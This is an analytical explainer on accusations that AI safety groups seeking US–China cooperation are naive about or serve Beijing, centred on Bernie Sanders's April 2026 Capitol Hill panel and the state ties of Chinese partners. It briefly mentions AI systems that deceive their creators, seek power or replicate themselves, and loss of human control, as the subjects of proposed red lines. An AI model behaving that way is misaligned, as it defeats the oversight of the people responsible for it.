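# Accusations of naivety and Chinese influence against AI safety groups that favour cooperation with China

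## The groups, their Chinese partners and the two accusations

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some organisations in the field think no country can do this alone, so they bring American and Chinese scientists together or argue for safety rules that both countries would follow. Critics accuse these groups of misjudging the Chinese party-state and, separately, of serving it. The evidence includes a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026, funding records and Chinese policy documents, and much of it is relevant to only one of the two accusations.

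### Why the groups want contact

The groups argue for contact because an AI disaster would not stay inside the country whose laboratory caused it. They worry about loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against human intentions and cannot be stopped, and about misuse, as when somebody uses a model to design a pathogen. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings, concluded that everyone gains when AI developers, including rivals, understand the dangers better. They concentrated on the United States and China because both are among the leaders in building powerful systems, and because relations are so strained that cooperation on safety was unlikely to arise by itself.

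According to the guide, the meetings were meant to leave participants better informed and more concerned, and to help lead to treaties or a global regulator. The guide also argues that each side may skip a burdensome safety measure because it assumes the other will, and that a public statement by experts from both countries could weaken that assumption. This argument is the part of the case most open to attack, because a statement should change what Washington expects of Chinese laboratories only if the Chinese signatories have some influence over those laboratories and the party leadership, or some insight into them.

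Such meetings are Track II dialogues, or talks between non-officials, who may have links to their governments but speak for themselves. Talks between governments are Track I. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the new round of Track I talks on AI that Washington and Beijing began in 2026.

The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others. In their guide, Guest and colleagues noted that Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and that some people associated with Pugwash lost influence because of the contact. They warned in October 2023, the month of the first meeting described below,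 that observers might likewise see US–China meetings on AI as "illegitimate or treacherous".

### The groups

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), an American nonprofit, works mainly on contact with China. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the 2023 guide, and Conor McGurk founded it that year as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's new board in a personal capacity.

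SAIF hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had held four meetings by the summer of 2025. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023, where participants called for coordinated action on safety research and governance. By IDAIS's account, later statements were more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" against developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they called for emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on ways to verify that developers and states are telling the truth. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems,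 and participants called for mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that an international body would help to verify.

After drafting their statements in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took them to senior Chinese officials and company executives. According to the organiser, IDAIS, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" at a private meeting, but this did not commit them to anything.

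SAIF also does its own research. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, invites applicants on its *Safe AI Forum* page to work on proposals for US–China agreements and methods for verifying them. SAIF staff presented such work at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026. According to CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), one SAIF fellow recommended ways for China to regulate its most advanced AI, and a visiting researcher described three approaches to verification between the two countries.

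Concordia AI, unlike the other groups, is itself Chinese. It is a social enterprise in Beijing whose founder, Brian Tse, studied at Tsinghua University, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and advised OpenAI around 2019. Tse said in *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that Concordia sits on Chinese standards committees, advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks and convenes international forums. It also publishes, in English, much of what foreigners read about AI safety in China. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) declared that no government or political group funds Concordia or is affiliated with it, and disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Both statements come from Concordia itself, though disclosing the fees gives readers more information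 than a claim of independence alone would.

The Future of Life Institute mainly campaigns in the West. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reported on its Washington conference, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the first IDAIS statement. China matters to such a campaign because people who want American developers to slow down are quickly told that Chinese developers would carry on.

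The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, is involved in the dispute through its researchers on Chinese AI. Their most relevant work, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. In July 2025 Carnegie also co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*). Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. However, Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, according to the notice beneath *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026), so papers by its fellows represent only the fellows' own views.

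The same names recur in this literature. Oliver Guest, for instance, co-wrote both the 2023 guide and the Carnegie paper. A critic may see a network here, and there is one, as in most small fields. The overlap also matters when weighing the evidence, because much of the detailed English-language writing on China's AI safety bodies comes from people who favour contact with them.

### The Chinese partners

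Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main point of contact. Yao, Zhang and the governance scholar Xue Lan all work there, and SAIF's staff visited its Institute for AI International Governance in March 2026 (I-AIIG, 2026). Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, so a conversation with a Tsinghua professor may reach further into government than one with an American professor would.

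The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute that builds large AI models. Guest and colleagues described it as a quasi-government organisation that receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing, and arguably has no American counterpart. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, works on risks from advanced AI. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements. The institute is one of the local bodies in this field. Beijing's government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in September 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of that year.

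The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition that includes Tsinghua and BAAI. Its leaders launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Those institutes test advanced models, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". An official at China's economic planning agency said in July 2025 that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government".

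None of these bodies is independent of the state in the way an American nonprofit can be, and the groups that deal with them have said so in print. Critics go further, and they use three terms that need explaining. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian bodies and the armed forces, which is why a civilian laboratory may interest an American security official. United front work is the Communist Party's effort to win over or use people and groups outside the party, at home and abroad. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.

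### What each accusation would have to show

The naivety charge is that a group has misjudged the party-state's aims, ideology or reliability. To support it, a critic has to establish what the group believed and show that the record contradicts it. Relevant evidence would include a Chinese safety commitment that the group presented as binding but nobody enforced, or a broken promise from earlier talks that the group had ignored. Proof that a partner has state ties counts for little if the group already knew about them. Two sets of writers did not simply take Beijing at its word. Guest and colleagues told organisers in 2023 to expect the Chinese participants to have closer government connections, which might limit what they could say. Singer and colleagues suspected that the party backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in global discussions, rather than out of deep concern about safety.

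They could still be naive in what they do. The 2023 guide suggests keeping military uses of AI mostly off the agenda, on the grounds that national security encourages zero-sum thinking while accidents threaten everyone. A sceptic can reply that military rivalry may well decide whether either government keeps a safety agreement. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Someone who accepts that assessment will think a meeting that avoids military uses leaves out the main subject. Sceptics may also fear that scientists will give away technical knowledge while discussing safety. Guest and colleagues recommended rules against this, but expected the added risk to be small because researchers who want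 to share an insight can already publish it.

The influence charge concerns whom a group's work serves, and people use it for three claims of very unequal weight.

The mildest claim is that the group's aims coincide with Beijing's. Comparing published positions is enough to show this, but the overlap proves very little because an agreement that prevented a loss of control would serve both countries. Aims that would disadvantage Beijing are more informative. The red lines of 2024 would restrain Chinese developers as well as American ones, and a verification scheme would require Chinese laboratories to accept checks. The critic would have a much better argument if a group dropped such demands whenever they became inconvenient to Beijing.

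A stronger claim is that Beijing uses the group, whether to improve China's image, to gather information or to slow American developers while Chinese developers press ahead. The group need not know this, so its good faith does not disprove the claim. The evidence has to come from Chinese conduct: a party document that sets the task, a partner that reports to a united front body, official media that exploit an event, and some sign that any of it worked. In a weak sense the claim is almost certainly true, since governments like to be seen with famous scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, attended the Shanghai dialogue and on the same visit met the city's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, the secretary spoke of "coordinating development with safety". But Hinton also used such meetings for his own ends, telling a vice minister of science and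 technology that AI must remain under human control.

The most serious accusation is that a group acts on Beijing's behalf. Proving this requires evidence that Beijing directs the group, such as an instruction, a payment tied to a task or a report back to an official. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) deals with relationships of this kind, requiring people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. Concordia openly advises Chinese government bodies, so a critic would have to prove that it also takes orders from them in its work abroad.

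More evidence for a milder claim is not evidence for a graver one. Shared opinions and conference photographs, however many there are, are compatible with nobody having given an order. The accused cannot prove that there was no secret instruction, but they can publish their funders, participants and conclusions. Track II practice can limit this disclosure. The 2023 guide advises organisers to keep confidential who said what, and to consider withholding some or all of the names. This helps people speak freely but also removes part of the record that might clear the accused.

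### The opposite accusation

In 2024 a critic on the left made the opposite accusation against people close to AI safety. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how money and effort can do the most good and that has close ties to AI safety. The article alleged that the movement's think tanks had used their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line and cast AI as an arms race. Its main example was the October 2022 ban on semiconductor exports to China. The critic saw the influence of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology behind the ban. The centre is a Georgetown University think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. Officials in a position to shape the ban had belonged to the centre and publicly argued for using export rules to hamper China's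 progress in AI.

That is decent evidence of where a policy idea came from, but it does not show that the funder steered the officials. Others infer Beijing's influence from much the same kinds of evidence (grants, careers and shared opinions).

Jacobin's target and the cooperation-oriented groups share some intellectual roots but have quite different views on China. The disagreement extends to AI companies. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the host of The Cognitive Revolution was struck by how often people assumed, in conversations about AI policy, that China would never slow down. Some of those conversations were with technical staff at leading developers.

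## The Capitol Hill panel of April 2026

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a discussion at the US Capitol with two AI researchers beside him and two more on video from China. It lasted about 75 minutes. Critics including the Treasury secretary and two members of Congress had attacked him before it began, and between them they made accusations of both naivety and Chinese influence. The whole discussion was public, so anyone can check the accusations against what the guests said.

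### The guests and the timing

Sanders announced the event on X as a discussion of the existential risks of AI and the need for international cooperation, and invited people to attend or watch the livestream. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) reprinted the post. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

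Two of the speakers attended in person: Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist from the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a University of Montreal AI researcher who had recently founded a nonprofit called Evitable. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online at seven in the morning Chinese time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Sanders introduced them by their official posts, Xue as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member. Hostile coverage cited the same committee against Sanders, who may have misjudged what the posts meant but did not conceal them.

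On 25 March, a month before the panel, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes broader rules. Fox News reported that Sanders's office described the aim as slowing AI development, and that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge. Sanders's critics linked the panel to this bill. Sanders presented the panel as a complement to the summit in Beijing, where President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about two weeks later. He told the panel he was "surprised and delighted" by press reports that AI might be on the summit's agenda.

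### What the critics claimed

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In the post, which Domino Theory quoted at length, he jibed that this was like asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, how to run the economy. Bessent also argued that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He was mostly accusing Sanders of naivety, for failing to see that the United States and China are competing over the rules as well as the technology. The Chávez remark hints at ideological sympathy, but Bessent did not accuse Sanders of working for anyone.

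Two days before the panel, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, cited Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party and the case of Manus in a post that Fox News quoted. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore, after the deal had closed. It had also stopped the founders from leaving China during its review. Harrigan wrote that Sanders wanted to give this same government "a seat at the table". He was the only one of the main critics to cite a recent Chinese action, and it is relevant to the charge of naivety because a government that undoes a finished deal might also abandon a safety agreement. But the case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a promise that also protected China, because Manus was an asset it wanted to keep.

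Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made a milder criticism. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. This too is closer to an accusation of naivety than of Chinese influence. It also assumes that inviting Xue and Zeng amounts to inviting the party, but whether it does depends on how their official posts bind them.

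Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, made the plainest influence charge. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* quotes him as saying that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back, and that the leaders of its ruling party encouraged socialist views in the United States for this purpose. He found it difficult to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive, but his claim did not depend on the answer, since people can be useful to Beijing without knowing it. However, Lonsdale was talking about the left in general, and the article does not report him alleging any instruction, payment or contact that would connect Sanders's panel with Beijing. The article also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called China's involvement "concerning", which could support a charge of either naivety or influence.

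Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders "a threat to national security". His reasons, as Crooks and Liars (2026) quoted them, were that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War and "embraces Chinese communism". Alleging sympathy with Beijing's ideology is the mildest kind of influence charge, but Crawford used it to support a much graver one. He sees classified material, so listeners may suppose that he is relying on it, but he cited none. The quoted remarks do not mention the panel, although Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* connected them with it and added that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

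All six men spoke before the panel met. Even Crawford's interview was online by that morning. They were therefore objecting to the invitation, or to Sanders himself, and could only guess what the guests would say.

The Washington Post's editorial board responded to the discussion with an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". The word "fantasy" makes it a charge of naivety. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a full transcript of the event, the board also wrote that Xue and Zeng "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". The transcript supports this only loosely. Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and its planned talks among many international efforts, which he complained were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Zeng mentioned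 that he had once briefed the Security Council. Xue did not propose a stronger UN role that evening, though he may well want one.

Others made similar criticisms. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* that "one might wonder whose side he's really on". This suggests disloyalty but makes no claim that Sanders could disprove. Grogan also reported a more definite complaint, that the guests' presence lent legitimacy to China's approach to AI. Senator Dave McCormick, in Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*, cited China's record of espionage and theft of intellectual property. That record is a good reason to guard laboratories, but it has little to do with a livestreamed talk in which nobody discussed secret research. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quoted a column that brought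 up Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's former vice-president. According to the column, the Soviets fooled Wallace, who hoped the American and Soviet systems would gradually grow alike.

### What Xue and Zeng said

Xue made the remark most useful to the critics near the end, when Sanders asked what history could teach about existential crises. Xue answered that the first thing to change was "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". He reasoned that a disruptive innovation could overturn the present order of companies, so the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. This is a poor argument, because the United States and China could be racing today even if a third country overtook them both tomorrow. It is also convenient for Beijing, since Americans who stop believing in a race have less reason to hurry. Tegmark and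 Krueger instead spoke as if a race were under way and ought to stop.

Xue acknowledged the geopolitical rivalry. He wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" within it where scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together, because, he argued, one unsafe country makes every country unsafe. Bessent's worry about standards partly applies here, since the United States would not be setting a joint standard alone, but the same would be true of a standard it wrote with Britain or Japan. Xue left open who would write the rules and who would check compliance.

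Xue then asked both countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. He thought a world in which "only a few countries and few companies have the most powerful tool" would be frightening. He did not mention chips or export controls, but a suspicious listener could take the remark as a hint about the American controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

When Sanders asked him directly about Chinese regulation, Xue spoke favourably of it but said the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He said regulators issue incomplete rules quickly and fix them later, work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is in clear danger. He explained that China started with general principles from the expert committee and developed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity before adopting narrower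 measures, such as those for generative AI services. Chinese companies had also signed an updated set of voluntary safety commitments in Shanghai the year before. Zeng added that ten ministries had recently issued interim rules on AI that imitates a human companion, partly to protect children.

No one asked either man about censorship, even when Xue spoke of new rules to ensure that online information is accurate and true. A reader commenting below the transcript regretted that the panel had ignored the danger of political elites using AI to entrench themselves, and suggested asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square. Sanders also did not press Xue on state surveillance or on whether Chinese companies keep their voluntary commitments. The lack of such questions supports the charge of naivety better than most of what the critics wrote. Sanders questioned Tegmark and Krueger just as gently,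 but nobody had accused them of speaking for a government.

Zeng spoke mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of work. He recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported a statement calling for a stop to it, because nobody has scientific evidence that it can be kept safe or a practical method for doing so. He also argued from the theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that a mathematical guarantee of complete safety may be impossible. (The theorems rule out a general method that works for every system, but proofs about particular systems are still possible.) He concluded that developers should make AI as safe as they can "before we move up".

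Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about what might come later. Krueger compared humanity's prospects under superintelligence with those of the species humans have driven extinct. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed, and imagined a "super altruistic" AI living alongside humans and animals if people first learned to treat other creatures better. He told the audience, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI". Together, his remarks amount to a call for everyone to wait until the science improves, and he made no exception for Chinese laboratories.

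Neither Xue nor Zeng asked the United States to slow down while China carried on, and neither mentioned data centres or export controls. Only Sanders brought up data centres, first their cost and later the public's opposition to them. The demands for restraint came mostly from the other two guests. Krueger wanted AI developers to slow down urgently, and Tegmark wanted the government to treat AI companies like sandwich shops, which must satisfy a health inspector before they sell anything. Bessent had predicted that foreigners would tell Americans how to regulate AI, but the most specific advice on regulation came from Tegmark, a professor in Massachusetts.

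A critic can still object that if American companies are ahead, as Bessent believes, they would lose more than their Chinese rivals from a worldwide halt to superintelligence. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but we can infer little from it about Zeng's motives, because Tegmark supports the same halt.

### The replies

Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen a few hours before the panel, in an exchange reported in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, and that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation". This was an effective reply to anyone who thought contact with China was disloyal in itself, but it did not show that Xue and Zeng were free to speak their minds. As the host of a panel, Sanders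 also had nothing to bargain with, unlike a president in negotiations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that makes the case for AI safety to conservatives, made a related point in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), saying that the government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

On 14 May Bessent said much the same, telling CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking" about best practices and about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In the same remarks, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), he said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. In September he discussed rogue AI agents and other dangers with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the United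 States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, even though Trump had just said he did not want a safety deal.

Bessent evidently accepts, then, that Washington can usefully discuss loss of control with Beijing. Nobody would infer from this that he serves Beijing, and nobody should infer it about Sanders either. Their disagreement is about leverage, and the data-centre bill weakens Sanders's position on that point. His moratorium would end when Congress passed new rules, whatever China did in the meantime, so it would restrain American builders but not Chinese ones. If Bessent is right that Beijing talks because it is behind, the bill would reduce its incentive to talk. He may be wrong, since a country that is behind may also refuse any agreement that would keep it there. But Sanders's comparison with Trump does not address the problem, and the naivety charge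 is more persuasive against the bill than against the panel.

The day after the panel, Sanders posted that he could not understand how anyone could ignore leading scientists who warn that AI might escape human control. His post answered people who doubt the danger, but Bessent had complained about who sets the rules. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office on 11 May, came closer to meeting that objection. It cited the panel and urged Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and agree on red lines, to ensure that AI models are safe, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Unlike the moratorium, a treaty would bind China. Sanders did not specify what technical information he meant, which anyone who shares McCormick's fears would want to know.

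Sanders was less careful with the Washington Post. Common Dreams reported that when another of the paper's editorials named his "worst idea yet", he replied that Jeff Bezos owns the paper and is spending heavily on AI and robotics. He was inferring a motive from money, much as people do when they accuse AI safety groups of serving Beijing.

Tegmark, Krueger and the Future of Life Institute do not appear to have answered the attacks afterwards, but both men had discussed China on stage. Tegmark argued that cooperation does not require trust. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other much, he said, but each side knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and that the other side knew it too. He expected that once security officials in both countries understood that the winner of a race to superintelligence would be the first to lose control, neither government would build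 it or let anyone else do so. His argument does not depend on Wallace's hope that the two systems would converge, and it is a good answer to the charge that cooperation rests on faith in Beijing's goodwill.

But Tegmark's argument works only once both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy them, as both sides in the Cold War already believed of nuclear war. A leader who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, the estimate from Geoffrey Hinton that Sanders quoted, might decide to gamble, especially if the rival had stopped. Each country would then need a way to check on the other, and nobody on the panel discussed verification.

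Krueger told the audience that "what about China?" is the most common response he gets when he argues for slowing down. He was sure that the US government had never gone to Beijing to explain that AI could kill everyone and to propose stopping together. If he is right, people who assume China would refuse have not tested that assumption, though nobody has shown that China would accept either.

### Evidence of influence

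By December 2025, according to Stoll, Sanders was already proposing a moratorium, and he presented his bill in March, so he cannot have taken the idea from a discussion in late April. His statement of 11 May did resemble Zeng's position on superintelligence. But Tegmark, who was also in the room, holds the same position, and the resemblance alone does not show which of them, if either, Sanders was following.

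Public remarks are also poor evidence of private direction. Xue and Zeng might well have spoken the same way whether they were independent or an official had told them to be agreeable. To tell which, a critic would need to know who suggested inviting them and whether either man cleared his remarks with anyone in Beijing. No critic produced a record of this. In a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, looked at state media and funding instead.

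Beijing could still benefit from a panel it had no part in arranging. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in US–China relations, similarly said in comments repeated by Domino Theory that Chinese state media were probably exploiting existing American arguments about data centres rather than planting them.

Something like this happened after the panel, when Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance called the evening a "joint warning" in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) and left out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger. The institute also credited Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, neither of which is in the transcript. Mutual recognition would be a large concession, because each country would have to accept the other's safety approvals. University press offices often exaggerate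 what their professors said, and that may be all that happened here. But Xue is the institute's dean and also chairs a state committee, and people who read only its account would think the speakers at an American senator's event had agreed on much more than they did.

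## What the Chinese partners' ties to party, state and army show

Most of the senior Chinese scientists who meet Western AI safety groups hold a state post, as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi do. Critics treat these posts, along with the partners' funding and military research, as signs that a group in contact with these partners is in contact with the Communist Party. The ties are fairly easy to establish but harder to interpret, because nearly every prominent Chinese scientist has a similar record.

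### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, including AI, makes the fullest case against the two men in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The paper describes Xue as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the expert committee on AI governance under the Ministry of Science and Technology. A counsellor advises the cabinet and is easily confused with a state councillor, a much higher-ranking official who sits in it. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Xue "was" the committee's chair, which may mean that he no longer held the post, or only that he held it in 2021, when the committee published ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control. He is also dean of Schwarzman College, a master's programme at Tsinghua that takes about four-fifths of its students from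 outside China.

Zeng's positions are more scientific, but most of them are in state bodies. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the risks of advanced AI that Zeng co-wrote, lists five affiliations for him, including the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", or keeping AI under control when it is more capable than people. He also co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that he led a meeting there in March 2026 at which more than 50 experts from various countries discussed a report on frontier AI, and that Xue attended as an adviser.

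The Bitcoin Policy Institute also compiled the men's appearances in Chinese state media. In November 2022 Zeng wrote an opinion piece for China Daily, an English-language party newspaper. He opposed "the building of exclusive groups" and used Xi Jinping's main foreign-policy slogan, about a community with a shared future for mankind. In May 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed him at length about the complaint that Western views dominate AI governance. Global Times, a party tabloid, has featured him on AI risk and governance at least four times since 2023. Xue told CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. China Daily and Global Times featured him at least six times in 2024 and 2025.

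Zeng's article is the strongest evidence on the list, because a scientist who repeats the leader's slogan under his own name is willing to help with official diplomacy, at least when he has little to lose. The counts are weaker evidence. Six appearances in two years is modest for one of the country's leading scholars of AI policy, and the party controls the main outlets in which a Chinese academic could appear.

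The institute also made mistakes that made its case look stronger. It placed Xue's CGTN interview less than three months before the April panel, but by its own dates the gap was fourteen months. It quoted CGTN's summary of the interview, which mentioned the "counterproductive nature" of the American restrictions, and later attributed the word "counterproductive" to Xue himself. It then claimed that he had repeated this position on Capitol Hill, where he did not mention export controls. It also accused both men of following a state-media script on the issues behind Sanders's moratorium, but none of the appearances it described was about data centres.

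With the mistakes removed, the record shows that the two men are government advisers who sometimes repeat official positions in official media. It would therefore be inaccurate to present them as private scholars, though Sanders never did.

### Why critics doubt that any partner is private

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the army can benefit from a laboratory without owning it. The armed forces commission research from universities and companies, civilian and defence institutes exchange staff, and state bodies help turn civilian inventions into military products. Xi has chaired a party commission on the policy since 2017.

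The China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry, is a member of CnAISDA, the coalition that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Singer and colleagues found that one arm of the centre offers testing services to the military industry and helps to develop the products of "military-civilian innovation". They were surprised that the centre was a member, because it had little connection to AI, and thought it might be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry.

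Two other laboratories show closer links. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarised an investigation by Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm. According to the investigators, Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and works with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute has had a director from a state defence-electronics group since 2020. That group built the policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. (This institute is a different body from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which hosts international safety meetings and works with Concordia, and critics who confuse the two would be accusing the wrong people.)

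The investigators' findings also make the contrast with the West less clear. They found that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had partly funded a 2022 project involving MIT, and counted 13 papers in which the Shanghai institute acknowledged money from the US National Science Foundation. MIT, where Max Tegmark teaches, also runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US Defense Department, but people don't regard Tegmark as a spokesman for the Pentagon. So defence work at a scientist's university is not enough by itself to support the accusation. Critics have a better argument when they point out that Chinese scientists have much less freedom to refuse the state.

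The law they usually cite is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. Lawyers disagree about how much that qualifying phrase limits the duty, but anyone who wanted to test the limit would have to do so in courts that answer to the party. The secrecy requirement is just as important, because a partner who had received a request could not lawfully tell a foreign colleague, which makes a denial less credible than it would be elsewhere.

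China's espionage law also affects what a partner can safely say. In 2023 China widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", without clearly defining the phrase. A researcher who told foreigners about a security failure at a Chinese AI company might reasonably worry about being accused of spying. The party is also present inside private organisations, because its constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more party members work together.

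These rules justify treating every partner as someone Beijing could call on, but they are not evidence that it has called on any particular partner. They apply to Xue, to a software engineer at a games company and to a retired teacher. A foreign group that avoided everyone under such a duty would have to avoid all Chinese citizens.

### Tsinghua University and the companies

Tsinghua is a public university with a long record of defence research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, puts it in the highest risk category of its *China Defence Universities Tracker* and notes that it has clearance for classified work. You Zheng, then a vice-president of the university, wrote in 2018 that the science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had entrusted Tsinghua with building a laboratory for military AI. You's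 statement is good evidence that Tsinghua is not a purely civilian partner, since it came from the university's own leadership.

Singer and colleagues explain that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national aims. Fu Ying, who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and signed the IDAIS statements of Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Of the regular Chinese participants, she is the hardest to describe as a scientist whose official ties are incidental. But Tsinghua is very large, so a critic who cites its military laboratory still has to connect that laboratory with the people who attend safety meetings, or show that something said in the meetings was useful to it.

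The companies have closer ties to the state. The signatories at the March 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which created TikTok. A state-backed fund owns one per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.AI abroad, grew out of research at Tsinghua. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua professor and signed the Venice statement. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than a billion yuan from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou.

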